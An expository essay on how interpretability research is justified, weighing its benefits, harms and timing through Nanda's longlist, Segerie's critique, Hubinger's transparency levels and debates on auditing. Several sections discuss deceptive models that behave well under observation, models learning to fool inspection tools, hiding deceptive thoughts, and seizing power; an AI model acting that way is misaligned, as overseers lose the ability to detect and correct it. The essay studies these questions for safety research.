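# Theories of impact for interpretability research: how its benefits, harms and timing are weighed

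## What interpretability research is and what its justification must show

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of AI models by studying their internal workings. It is needed because nobody writes the rules that a large language model follows. Engineers set up a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations with billions of numbers called weights, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Even if the finished model works very well, the people who trained it cannot tell from the weights why it gave one answer rather than another.

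People can also study a model through its inputs and outputs alone, which is called behavioural or black-box testing. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, compare the shift towards studying models' internals to a shift in psychology, where behaviourists treated the mind as a black box until cognitive neuroscience gave researchers something better to study. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the computations a network performs. Its most ambitious aim is to reverse engineer the whole network and describe what it does as explicitly as pseudocode would. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into simpler components, proposing what each component does, and checking whether the proposal is right.

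### A network with two numbers

The basic terms are easiest to see in an invented network, far smaller than any real one, that reads a sentence and has two internal numbers to work with. These two numbers are its activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations come out differently for every input. (A real language model computes thousands of them for each word, at each of many layers.)

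Suppose the network has to track three topics: cats, cars and poison. With only two numbers, it cannot reserve one for each topic, but it can give each topic a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. Multiplying the activations by a topic's direction, number by number, and adding the results gives a reading of how strongly that topic is present.

| The sentence mentions | Activations | Cat reading | Car reading | Poison reading |
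|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| cars | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| poison | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| cats and poison | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three directions is a feature, a pattern in the activations that appears to stand for a concept. The first number alone means very little, since it changes for all three topics. Neurons in real networks often behave like this too. Bereska and Gavves give the example of one that responds to images of both cats and cars. Superposition means that a network packs in more features than it has neurons.

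The last two rows show the drawback of this packing. When a sentence mentions cats and poison together, each reads at half strength, and when it mentions all three topics, the activations are the same as for a sentence that mentions none. The packing is therefore worthwhile only if the topics seldom occur together. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model that works on this principle. Let *x* be the list of topics present, *h* the activations and *W* the table of directions. The network compresses by *h = Wx* and recovers the topics by *x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)*, where *b* is an adjustable offset and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. With *b* at zero, ReLU removes the −0.5 readings in the table. As the topics become rarer, the toy network fits more of them into the same two numbers.

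A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property. Here it would learn from labelled sentences that a poison reading above zero means poison. Training a probe requires knowing what to look for, but a researcher who opens a real model does not know the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It learns a large set of features from many recorded activations, so that a few of the features are enough to rebuild any one recording. In the small network, it would ideally turn the two numbers into three, two of which would usually be zero. Someone then has to label each learned feature by looking at the sentences that activate it, and the label may be wrong.

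A circuit is a group of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out a computation. For example, if a later part of the network responds only when the cat and poison readings are both positive, and then makes the model more likely to advise ringing a vet, that path is a circuit. Steering means changing the model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. Adding the poison direction to the activations for a sentence about cats gives (0.5, −0.87), the same as for a sentence that mentions both cats and poison. If a user asks what to feed a cat, the steered model will then advise them to ring a vet.

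The features in this example are known because they are invented, but researchers have not settled what should count as a feature in a real model. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units of a network's representations that do not break down into simpler independent factors. They reject a narrower definition, which requires a feature to be a pattern that people can put into words, because a model may rely on patterns that mean nothing to humans.

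### From understanding to lower risk

A theory of impact, or theory of change, is the chain of causes by which a piece of research is expected to make AI safer. Researchers in the field routinely ask each other for one. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study, asked its participants for the theory of change behind the research direction they thought most valuable, and whether that direction could backfire.

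Such a chain might begin with researchers building a probe that detects when a model is concealing something from its user. A company's safety team runs the probe on a new model before release. The probe fires on tasks where behavioural tests had found nothing, so the company postpones the release and retrains the model. As a result, a deceptive model, meaning one that behaves well under observation in order to pursue other ends later, never reaches the public.

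All the links have to hold. If there are four, and each has a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain has about a 24% chance of holding. The link at which a decision changes is easy to overlook. If the company had already planned to postpone, the probe would have contributed nothing to safety, however accurate it was. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition by defining an action as a decision that people make in response to an interpretability finding and would not otherwise have made. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) thinks that current methods fall short at this link because, although they have got much better at explaining the insides of models, they "rarely connect understanding to action".

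### Why a list of benefits is not enough

The best-known collection of such theories is Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), which lists 19 arguments he had heard for the work, from auditing models to enabling regulation. Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at the AI company Anthropic, put the post together in one to three hours and called its contents scattered and early-stage. One entry is a rejection of the whole exercise, on the grounds that it is hard to imagine a world in which understanding our black-box systems would not help.

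Roman Leventov, a contributor to the same online forum, replied to that entry in a comment on 16 June 2023. He thought the real question was whether interpretability could also do harm, for instance by speeding up AI capabilities more than it improves safety. He argued that a theory of impact should therefore explain why the benefits "are expected to outweigh potential harms, timeline shortening, and new risks". His comment links to another post, *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023).

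Two months later, on 17 August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) wrote almost the same sentence in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a much longer and more widely read critique. He said that the theory of impact should not simply list benefits, and that it was important to explain why these outweigh the possible negative effects. He also wanted to hear how the theory "can save time and mitigate any new risks". This is slightly more than Leventov had asked for. Leventov would accept some lost time if the benefits were large enough to outweigh it, while Segerie, taken literally, wants the research to save time.

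Showing that benefits outweigh harms requires comparing them. Even nineteen good reasons for doing something do not justify it until someone has also considered the harms, because a single large harm could in principle outweigh all nineteen.

In this literature, timelines are estimates of how long it will take until AI systems of a given, usually dangerous, level of ability exist. Safety research can shorten them through a capability externality, an unintended gain in what AI systems can do. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) reports that the discovery of induction heads, circuits that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, led to better designs for language models. Potts offers this as proof that the field is useful. Leventov would have to count the same finding as a harm, because the sooner dangerous systems arrive, the less time there is for all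 safety work, including interpretability.

Leventov used "new risks" to mean dangers that would not exist without the research, and he named two. In the first, described in *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, an AI good enough at interpretability works out the algorithms inside its own network, rewrites itself as ordinary code, and then repeatedly improves that code without costly retraining. The second is a security risk, because an attacker can use a good map of a model's insides to learn what to alter.

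In December 2023 Leventov extended the demand to all safety research in *Assessment of AI safety agendas*. People who compare causes commonly multiply three factors: the size of the problem, how solvable it is and how few others work on it. Leventov wanted to add a factor for uncertainty about whether the work helps or hurts. The discussion of his post included placeholder values from a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for a generic large project against AI risk. They give the project a 97.3% chance of having no effect and, if it does have one, a 30% chance that the effect is bad. That works out to about a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of hurting. Users can change all these values, and nobody derived them from evidence about interpretability. But if the two chances are anywhere near this close, an argument that mentions only the chance of helping leaves out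 a good deal.

### Six questions for any justification

Anyone who justifies interpretability research as a way to lower risk should be able to answer six questions, drawn from the causal chain and the demands of Leventov and Segerie.

1. What does the research produce? It could be a probe, a labelled set of features or a general finding about how networks learn, and each of these would start a different chain. "Understanding" is too vague to trace any further. Orgad and colleagues grade work by how precisely it spells out the action it would support, with the remark that a finding "could inform safety research" at the bottom of the scale.

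2. Who uses it, and which decision changes? A developer, a clinician and a policymaker need quite different things from an explanation. Most methods also need direct access to a model's weights, which companies often keep to themselves, so the only people able to use a safety tool on the most powerful models may be those whose product it could hold back. Answers to this question are often thin. Orgad and colleagues report that at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them not actionable enough.

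3. What would happen without it? The difference is the counterfactual value of the research. Someone else might have made the same discovery, or a cheaper method might have done the job. On AxBench, a benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite, plain prompting and fine-tuning (a further round of training) often beat interpretability methods at steering language models.

4. What harm does it do, including faster AI progress? Besides the harms that Leventov named, there is false assurance, which is confidence in a system's safety that the evidence does not support. Segerie warned that it is too easy for people to believe that they have begun to understand a model, and to feel that they are getting guarantees when they have very little.

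5. Will it be ready in time? This depends on timelines, and so on the answer to question 4. If a discovery brings a reliable auditing tool forward by three months and dangerous systems forward by six, the tool is now three months further behind than before.

6. What result would show that it is failing? In most of machine learning a new method has to do better on an established benchmark, and Orgad and colleagues observe that interpretability has no agreed standard of this sort. Segerie complained that the field does not really know what it is aiming for and relies too much on lucky finds. A research programme that no result could embarrass would look equally successful whether or not it was lowering risk, and then there is nothing to weigh against the harms.

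Researchers have taken five main positions on the value of interpretability research. Some, as in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, hold that understanding is useful in many ways at once and that the case for it need not depend on a single plan. More ambitious researchers hope to understand a network so completely that the explanation itself could show the system to be safe. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to demonstrate that the work is useful on concrete tasks and to compare it with standard alternatives. Segerie thinks that other safety work achieves more for the same effort. He kept those priorities in a later review of his post, although he had grown more hopeful about interpretability and called some of his original claims "now incorrect". *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* presents the most pessimistic view, that most of this research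 will lead to more capable AI rather than to better oversight, so its success would by default make the world more dangerous.

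## The case that understanding is worth having without a single plan

Most defences of this position start from Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. His introduction mentions 19 arguments, but the list now has 20 entries, probably because he added the last one later. He warned that some of them overlap. One entry rejects the whole exercise, and the other 19 fall into six groups according to how they would lower risk.

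### Six ways of lowering risk

Three entries describe how interpretability could help the rest of alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the ends their developers intend. When a model gives a bad answer, researchers who can look inside it may find out why. They could also check whether dangers so far described only in theory occur in real models. If large models take too long to interpret by hand, researchers might train AI systems of roughly human ability to do it.

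Two entries concern auditing, which means checking a finished model for unwanted goals before release. Nanda lists detecting deception separately because he thought it much easier than a full audit. An auditor might detect deception by examining random parts of the model.

Six entries on the list concern better training. People who grade a model's answers could reward those it reached for the right reasons. Developers could look for misalignment during training, before the model can hide it, and stop a bad run early, which would leave them money for more attempts. Developers who build a stronger system out of weaker ones in steps could inspect it at each step. They could also put an interpretability tool into the training objective, though researchers disagree about whether the model would then learn to fool the tool. The last entry on the list, a variation on this idea, would penalise a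 model whose behaviour takes a long explanation, in the hope of favouring models that report what they know over models that work out what a human would believe.

Two entries are about predicting future systems. Nanda hoped for something like scientific laws of how networks change as they grow, and gave the example of induction heads, which show that a model can gain an ability suddenly during training. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied that researchers had found the sudden gain with a behavioural test, by having the model copy random sequences at intervals during training. Interpretability research then showed that the jump coincided with the appearance of the heads. In his later review, Segerie still knew of no case in which interpretability had reliably predicted a future system.

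Five entries concern coordination and regulation. Companies that can inspect each other's systems have more reason to trust each other, and regulators can write better rules if tools exist for checking compliance. Customers and the public might come to expect a company to interpret a model before releasing it. Nanda also passes on an analogy from Chris Olah, one of the field's pioneers, that someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood will not notice that nobody has analysed the structure. A commenter warned that openness could backfire, citing a formal model of an AI race in which more information has odd, non-linear effects on how much the competitors spend on safety.

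The remaining entry, microscope AI, means training a system to do a complex task, working out how the system does it, and then doing the task ourselves without deploying the system. Segerie dismissed this in 2023, partly because researchers who had looked inside AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, found only concepts that people already knew. He made an exception for work by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to skilled chess players, but he still expected future general-purpose systems to teach us such things directly.

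### Reasons not to choose among them

Nanda later thought the list was still basically right in its main point, that interpretability could help in many ways. He was unsure how often researchers should think about theories of impact, but he thought it better to have several in mind than to plan backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the six groups has a 10% chance of noticeably lowering risk. If these chances were independent, the probability that at least one group works would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. They are not independent, because nearly all the groups need correct explanations of large models. Suppose instead that researchers have a 30% chance of getting such explanations, and that each group then has a one-in-three chance of working. Each group's overall chance is still 10%, but the probability that at least one works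 falls to 0.3 × (1 − (2/3)⁶), or about 27%. That is still much better than the 10% chance from relying on one route, but having several routes does not help in the 70% of cases where the explanations are wrong.

Segerie raised a different objection, that people who pursue many goals at once tend to serve each of them badly. He argued that people who want more coordination between companies, for example, should work on that directly. He later gave this point less weight but did not drop it.

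Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, rejected Segerie's whole way of judging the field. He replied that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have had trouble justifying astronomy by its practical value. Ngo thought that alignment researchers spend too much time working backwards from the outcome they want. He wanted them to start from questions on which experiments give useful feedback, and follow the answers. He thought interpretability was clearly the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning (the training of large neural networks) works, and that this was enough reason to recommend it.

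Segerie answered that this proves too much, since the only way to tell whether a research direction is promising is to examine the particular arguments for and against it. Ngo replied that many of Segerie's complaints amounted to not seeing how something could be done, which nobody sees until someone invents a technique for it. Ngo has a point, because failing to foresee a use is weak evidence that there is none, but the same defence could be made for research that will never have a use.

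Another commenter doubted that interpretability is the best route to understanding. Theorists already study learning in neural networks directly, for example through the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks change during training. The commenter thought interpretability was most useful for finding where such theories fail. Ngo thought that a grand theory would have to connect networks to the world they learn from, and that the kernel would not help much with this. A third participant said such a theory would have to explain why a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello develops an internal model of the game, which is surprising under most current theories. Interpretability researchers found this by looking inside the network, so the field has produced facts that theorists need, even if it is not the only way to study deep learning.

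Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also replied to Segerie, who had asked what DeepMind expected to achieve with its interpretability work. Speaking for himself, Shah called the work a bet on "new affordances", meaning new things researchers could do with a model and then build alignment techniques on. One example involved debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the better answer. If a tool could verify what topics a model is thinking about, each debater could criticise the other's hidden reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Shah admitted it was unclear how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. He also hoped for tools that find the consideration that decides a model's answer, so that testers could design situations to flip it. After an accident, similar tools might show whether the model had been deceptive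 or had merely lacked a fact.

Shah agreed with Ngo that nobody can predict which of these will work out. But he said he would not be doing basic interpretability research if his goal were a principled understanding of deep learning, and he used tests to choose projects. He had grown less excited about working out by hand how a network carries out a simple algorithm, because such projects kept reusing the same techniques. He was keener on practical tasks such as fixing a fault in a model, because researchers who have misunderstood the model will fail at the task and so discover their mistake. He did not necessarily expect interpretability to beat other methods at these tasks yet. His version of the argument is easier to check than Ngo's, since it would have failed if a research programme went on for years without producing any new affordances.

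Shah added that Segerie's objections applied to far more than interpretability. He argued that if a technique is suspect because it has other uses, or because training against it teaches the model to trick it, then so is every method for building aligned models. He wished Segerie had instead written a post against almost every theory of impact of alignment. Segerie has since come to agree partly with both critics. In his review he wrote that he should have been more charitable to the indirect effects of understanding models, and that he had become more sympathetic to exploratory work that may offer options nobody knows about yet.

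Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, gives the broadest defence in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which answers six sceptical views. Some sceptics think networks are too complex to explain. Potts points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by humans, so they should be easier to study than living things, whose complexity does not deter biologists. He compares the view that AI can do without theories to structural engineers saying they do not need models of wind shear. Other sceptics cite the Bitter Lesson, the observation that simple methods with more computing power beat designs based on human knowledge. Potts replies that researchers studied the limits of language models' early method for tracking word order and found replacements. These helped models read very long texts, which scaling up the early method would not have achieved.

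Potts's essay is a better defence of interpretability as a science than as a way to lower risk, because he has a much weaker answer to the complaint that interpretability is not helping with safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users to an extreme degree, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability over the long term for when such tests start to fail. He even advises the field to diversify away from AI safety.

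### Auditing, link by link

Auditing a trained model looks like one of the most straightforward benefits on Nanda's list. A developer trains a system, checks it for misalignment and deploys it only if confident that it is safe. Nanda thought that this could work even on a very sophisticated deceiver, because a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts. If aliens were reading his mind, he wrote, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts without their noticing. (A later commenter thought that he had the analogy the wrong way round, and that a group of five-year-olds would be closer.)

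Shah, commenting under the list, saw no great story for how the audit would help even if it worked. If it finds that the model is fine, the model would have been fine without it. If it finds that the model would kill everyone, the developer holds it back, but another laboratory accidentally destroys the world by trying the same approach without the tools, or without the care to use them.

The audit lowers the risk of disaster by *p × d × s*, where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *d* is the chance that the audit detects the danger if it is there, and *s* is the chance that detecting it prevents the disaster rather than changing who causes it. With invented values of 20% for *p* and 80% for *d*, the reduction is 16 percentage points if *s* is 100%, but only 1.6 points if *s* is 10%. Nanda's entry covers *p* and *d*, while Shah's doubts are about *s*.

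Shah saw one way *s* could be higher. The developer could show everyone else the evidence, giving alignment research time to catch up. For this to matter, people must have been unsure about the danger beforehand, the evidence must convince most of them, and the extra time must change the outcome. He was sceptical about global coordination, especially as AI gets cheaper to build.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, was more concerned with what the developer does after a bad result. A developer who trains a new model with the same people and methods will probably get the same result unless they understand what went wrong. Finding a fault therefore helps directly only if the developer can understand and fix it. He thought that audits would suit developers who already have good reason to trust their methods, as quality control. This limits how often an audit would save anyone, though audits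 might also reassure others that the developer is not cutting corners.

Another commenter offered three replies. If the tools become widely available, every major laboratory might build them into its work, leaving no careless competitor. The developer whose model fails the audit might be far enough ahead to have time to try again. Or it could announce that a certain design keeps producing unsafe models, and the other laboratories might take this seriously. Shah agreed with all of this. In March 2023 he added that he had understated the value of auditing. Competitors who know that a developer audits its models thoroughly may worry less about what it will release, and so race less.

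A bad result might also fail to stop even the first developer. One commenter expected somebody to deploy any model that was mostly useful, citing the image generator DALL·E, which was being released even though it tended to draw nurses as women and chief executives as men. Another doubted that people would act on a warning about anything less serious than a workable plan to kill many people.

The entry on auditing thus leaves out at least four links:

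- The people in charge have to act on a bad result.
- The developers have to understand the fault well enough to avoid repeating it.
- They need enough time to use what they have learned.
- Their competitors have to run similar checks or heed the warning.

Better interpretability would help directly with the second of these. The others depend mostly on companies and governments. The norms and regulation on Nanda's list could supply some of them, but then auditing would no longer be a separate route to safety that works even if coordination fails. The list therefore offers less protection against one route failing than its length suggests.

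### How much science, and at what risk

Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind has since narrowed its focus. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its move away from ambitious reverse engineering towards chosen problems and proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for safety problems expected later. David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, replied with *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), a talk he published as a blog post. He recalls that Venetian glassmakers in 1600 were doing practical, valuable work making lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope, and the city's senators doubled his salary because it made distant ships visible. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

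A reader objected that Galileo was not being idle, because he had long struggled with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would shed light on them. Bau agreed and edited the post to say more about the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The corrected story supports curiosity about a well-chosen question, so someone still has to choose the question. Like Ngo's example of electricity, the story was also picked with hindsight, and speakers don't mention the curious investigations that led nowhere.

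These examples are still a good reason to fund some interpretability research without demanding a plan from every project, because that demand would have ruled out some very valuable science. They are much less help in deciding how much to fund. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The argument from basic science applies equally well to the first ten researchers and the next hundred, so it can't be used to decide when to stop adding more. Ngo himself conceded, based on Segerie's figures for junior researchers, that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

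The argument is weaker still on harm. To cheer up discouraged colleagues, Potts lists four fields that were once dismissed as irrelevant. People recognized the importance of theoretical physics after the atomic bomb, of number theory through encryption, of information theory through digital communication, and of neural networks only recently. But the atomic bomb is a strange example for anyone who wants research to lower the risk of catastrophe, and neural networks are the source of the risk that interpretability is supposed to reduce.

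Ngo repeated his argument in the discussion of DeepMind's new approach, this time using Newton and Darwin as examples. He called mechanistic interpretability one of about two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Shah answered that the vast majority of progress comes from engineering-type work, in which he included much of what most people would call science. Another commenter asked whether open-ended curiosity had also got humanity into its current mess.

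In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify this kind of worry for science as a whole, focusing mainly on dangers from advanced biotechnology. He estimated that spending on science does about 70 times as much good as his benchmark for other spending. In his model, the benefits outweigh the harms if new scientific dangers add less than roughly 0.15% a year to expected mortality, provided that none of them could end civilisation. Once he allows for that possibility, the case becomes "considerably murkier". The forecasts he used also differed widely. Domain experts put the annual risk of extinction 140 times higher than superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) did. Many who support interpretability for the sake of safety already believe that AI could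 end civilisation, so they cannot rely on the good record of past science and have to estimate what interpretability research in particular might do.

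## The case that complete understanding could show a system to be safe

Some researchers want to make AI safer by understanding a network so completely that they can say what it will never do. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of this aim. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wanted to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". He called this the "north star" of his team's research, but admitted that it was highly speculative and had a significant chance of not working.

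Testing alone cannot show that a system is safe, because it covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. If a model passes a million independent tests, its failure rate on similar inputs is below three in a million, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that answers a hundred million prompts a day could still fail 300 times a day. The tests are even weaker evidence about unusual inputs, where a deceptive model would be most likely to misbehave.

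### How the check would work

Researchers would first decompose the model into features and label each one. They would then search the features, and the connections between them, for anything that carries out a dangerous aim. If they found nothing, the developer would deploy the model. Otherwise the developer would retrain it and the researchers would start again.

The case begins with features because nobody could go through a network's possible states one by one. A layer with 1,000 activations, each either high or low, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A list of features would be far shorter, even if it ran to millions. Olah hoped that a complete list would let researchers cover everything a model might do.

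In the invented network with two activations, the complete list of features is cats, cars and poison. The network needs the poison feature to recommend a vet, so the feature is not alarming in itself. An inspector would check what it leads to. The network would be dangerous if a path ran from the cat and poison features to the advice that a food is fine for cats. If the inspector has traced every path and found none like this, no sentence, tested or untested, can trigger one. But if the list leaves out a fourth feature, the dangerous path might start there.

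Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a less absolute version of the aim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He described a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A developer would scan the model, try to fix the problems and scan it again, as a doctor uses MRI scans before and after treatment.

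Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, also wants to understand networks fully, but he expects benefits along the way. His *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives his personal views, compares current methods to fixing a program by making it print a few values on each run. Programmers who switch to a debugger, which shows them the program's whole state, often discover at once that several of their assumptions were false. Gao thinks a similar view of a network would help most where two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming. He also argues that if researchers know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least they will see when it is about to fail. Neither benefit requires a complete list of features, so Gao's argument could hold even if Olah's hope of ruling out lies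 altogether is never realised.

### Hubinger's eight levels

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, tried to work out how good the tools would have to be to deal with a model that is trying to deceive its inspectors. His *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) divides the problem into eight levels. He thought that developers who cannot see how training changes a model have to get it right on the first try, and he was very sceptical that humanity could do this.

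Hubinger's levels distinguish best-case transparency, which means choosing a part of the model and understanding it well, from worst-case transparency, which means answering a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain algorithm anywhere. They also depend on whether a tool still works when developers train against it. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers penalise the model whenever the tool shows this. If the tool is robust, the model would stop caring about coins, but with a weaker tool it might go on caring about them in a way that the tool misses.

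| Level | What researchers could do | Use against a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the important parts of a trained model | Might reveal deception by luck |
| 2 | Understand why those parts developed during training | No guarantee |
| 3 | Train a chosen part to have a property without fooling the tool | No guarantee |
| 4 | Tell whether a property exists anywhere in a model that is not evading inspection | None |
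| 5 | Tell how such a property arose during training | None |
| 6 | Train a property out of the whole model, provided it never becomes deceptive | Might prevent deception by removing something it requires |
| 7 | Find any property, and how it arose, in a model that is evading inspection | Detects deception |
| 8 | Train against what the tools find in such a model | Removes deception |

At levels 4 and 5, interpretability tools work only on models that are not deceptive, but researchers cannot tell which models those are. If the tools find no problem, the model could be safe, or it could be deceptive in a way the tools missed.

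Segerie wrote that only levels 7 and 8 offer any way to combat deception. This leaves out level 6, which Hubinger considered the tipping point. At that level, developers could remove something deception depends on before the model becomes deceptive. Hubinger's example is long-term planning, since a model that plans only a short way ahead may have no reason to behave well now in order to misbehave later. This approach fails if deception can arise without what they removed. Hubinger admitted that even a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and so act like one with a long horizon.

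Hubinger expected level 6 to be easier than level 7 because the tools would only have to withstand gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps. He considered gradient descent simple enough to understand, whereas at level 7 the tools have to withstand a model that may be as clever as a human. Hubinger thought such a model could hide its thoughts even without the feedback that Nanda said it would lack. It could resolve to behave well until something very strange happens, and hardly think about deception in the meantime.

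In 2022 Hubinger thought researchers had made meaningful progress on level 2 but essentially none on level 3. A year later Segerie put the field at level 2 and noted that it had already run into negative results at level 4. Hubinger expected researchers to solve parts of several levels at once rather than complete them in order. But the field was still far from having tools that could confirm that a capable model is not deceiving anyone.

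### Whether danger would show up in a list

Segerie thought the plan to enumerate features was bound to fail. If a feature responds to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may only be able to recognise a gun. He compared features to atoms, which reveal little about whether the substance they make up is harmful. A model's awareness of its own situation probably consists of ordinary parts, such as information about the date, its location and its users' needs. Removing these would make the model less competitive.

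Olah and his colleagues had anticipated some of this. They expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour, so even a harmless model would probably have features for deception. They hoped to show that these features are not used in certain circuits. Segerie dismissed this as the same plan restated in terms of circuits, but it answers his comparison with atoms, because circuits are combinations of features.

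Features can combine in too many ways for anyone to inspect every combination. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs. Olah hoped that features come in families, which researchers could understand as a group. Some language models, for example, appear to have neurons for a particular word in a particular language, and a researcher who understood the pattern would not have to study every word in every language. Olah also had evidence that related neurons in vision models cluster together. But superposition has made such structure much harder to find in language models, so most of his examples come from vision models.

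Segerie also pointed out that a model can do part of its thinking outside itself. If it looks up instructions in a recipe book and follows them, its plan is in the book. He quoted Hubinger's related worry that a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. A complete list of the model's current plans would then include nothing about a takeover, yet the model might still attempt one when the chance came. A defender could reply that a complete explanation would cover the general machinery the model uses to make plans. But inspectors would then have to predict what that machinery will do in situations nobody has seen, which is much harder than searching a list.

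*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, written by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team in a personal capacity, argues that there may not even be a complete list of features to find. Researchers have good evidence that networks represent many things as directions in their activations. But the plan to enumerate features works only if the whole computation consists of operations on such directions and each direction means something to a human on its own, which is a much stronger claim.

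The stronger claim could fail if, for example, a chess network always moved its knights correctly by using a scattered collection of circuits and rules of thumb, without having any feature for the rule. A network might also have features that make no sense in isolation. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, and a network could have a similar counter that corresponds to nothing in its input or output.

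Adding more features can make the explanation worse. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but an oversized sparse autoencoder might learn nine, one for each coloured shape. The longer list would be just as accurate but would hide that the model treats colour and shape separately. The essay's author works on sparse autoencoders and thinks they can be useful without the strong hypothesis, so the criticism is only of the plan to list every feature.

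This also makes progress hard to measure. Amodei wrote that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. One reason for such high estimates is that models can output many facts for which nobody has found a feature. If models encode some of those facts the way the chess network encodes how knights move, the missing features may not exist. Researchers could then list every feature and still be unable to explain much of what the model does.

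### Proving that something is absent

Nanda used to believe interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one, because a model's thoughts seem harder to fake than its answers. In May 2025, shortly after Amodei's essay, Nanda argued against his old view. He thought he had been right about the flaws in behavioural testing but had overlooked equally serious ones in interpretability. He concluded that no current approach would provide high reliability against a system far more intelligent than humans. He tentatively took high reliability to mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

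One of his reasons is that the decomposition is incomplete. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations with some error and miss some features, and researchers can misread the features they find. Models also seem to have a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guessed that deception would be part of the cleaner structure, but he couldn't be sure. Researchers also have no ground truth for checking whether an explanation is right.

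The incompleteness matters so much because researchers are trying to prove that a model has no deceptive circuits. Finding one would teach them something important, but if they find none, they may have missed one. Nanda asked whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, 99%, or 99.99%.

A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being deceptive, and an inspection catches 80% of deceptive models with no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance that the model is deceptive is still 0.04 / 0.84, or about 5%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the inspection would have to catch 99.6% of deceptive models. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, researchers would need to try the inspection on about 750 deceptive models and catch every one. They would have to make most of these models themselves, and a naturally deceptive model might not look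 the same inside.

In 2023 a commenter on Segerie's critique wrote that nearly complete understanding of a model would require an explanation that someone could use to build a system as good as the original would have been with 90% of the training. For a model with a trillion weights, such an explanation might be a thousand times shorter than the model and still run to 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. The commenter thought existing explanations were very far from this, since a model rebuilt from one usually performed worse than a much smaller model.

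Gao is more hopeful about the same gap. Researchers can test an explanation by replacing the model's real activations with the ones the explanation predicts and checking whether the model still performs well. They can also disrupt everything outside a proposed circuit. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far. Gao concludes that the field has good measures with plenty of room for progress, and he wants researchers to give more credit for passing stricter ones.

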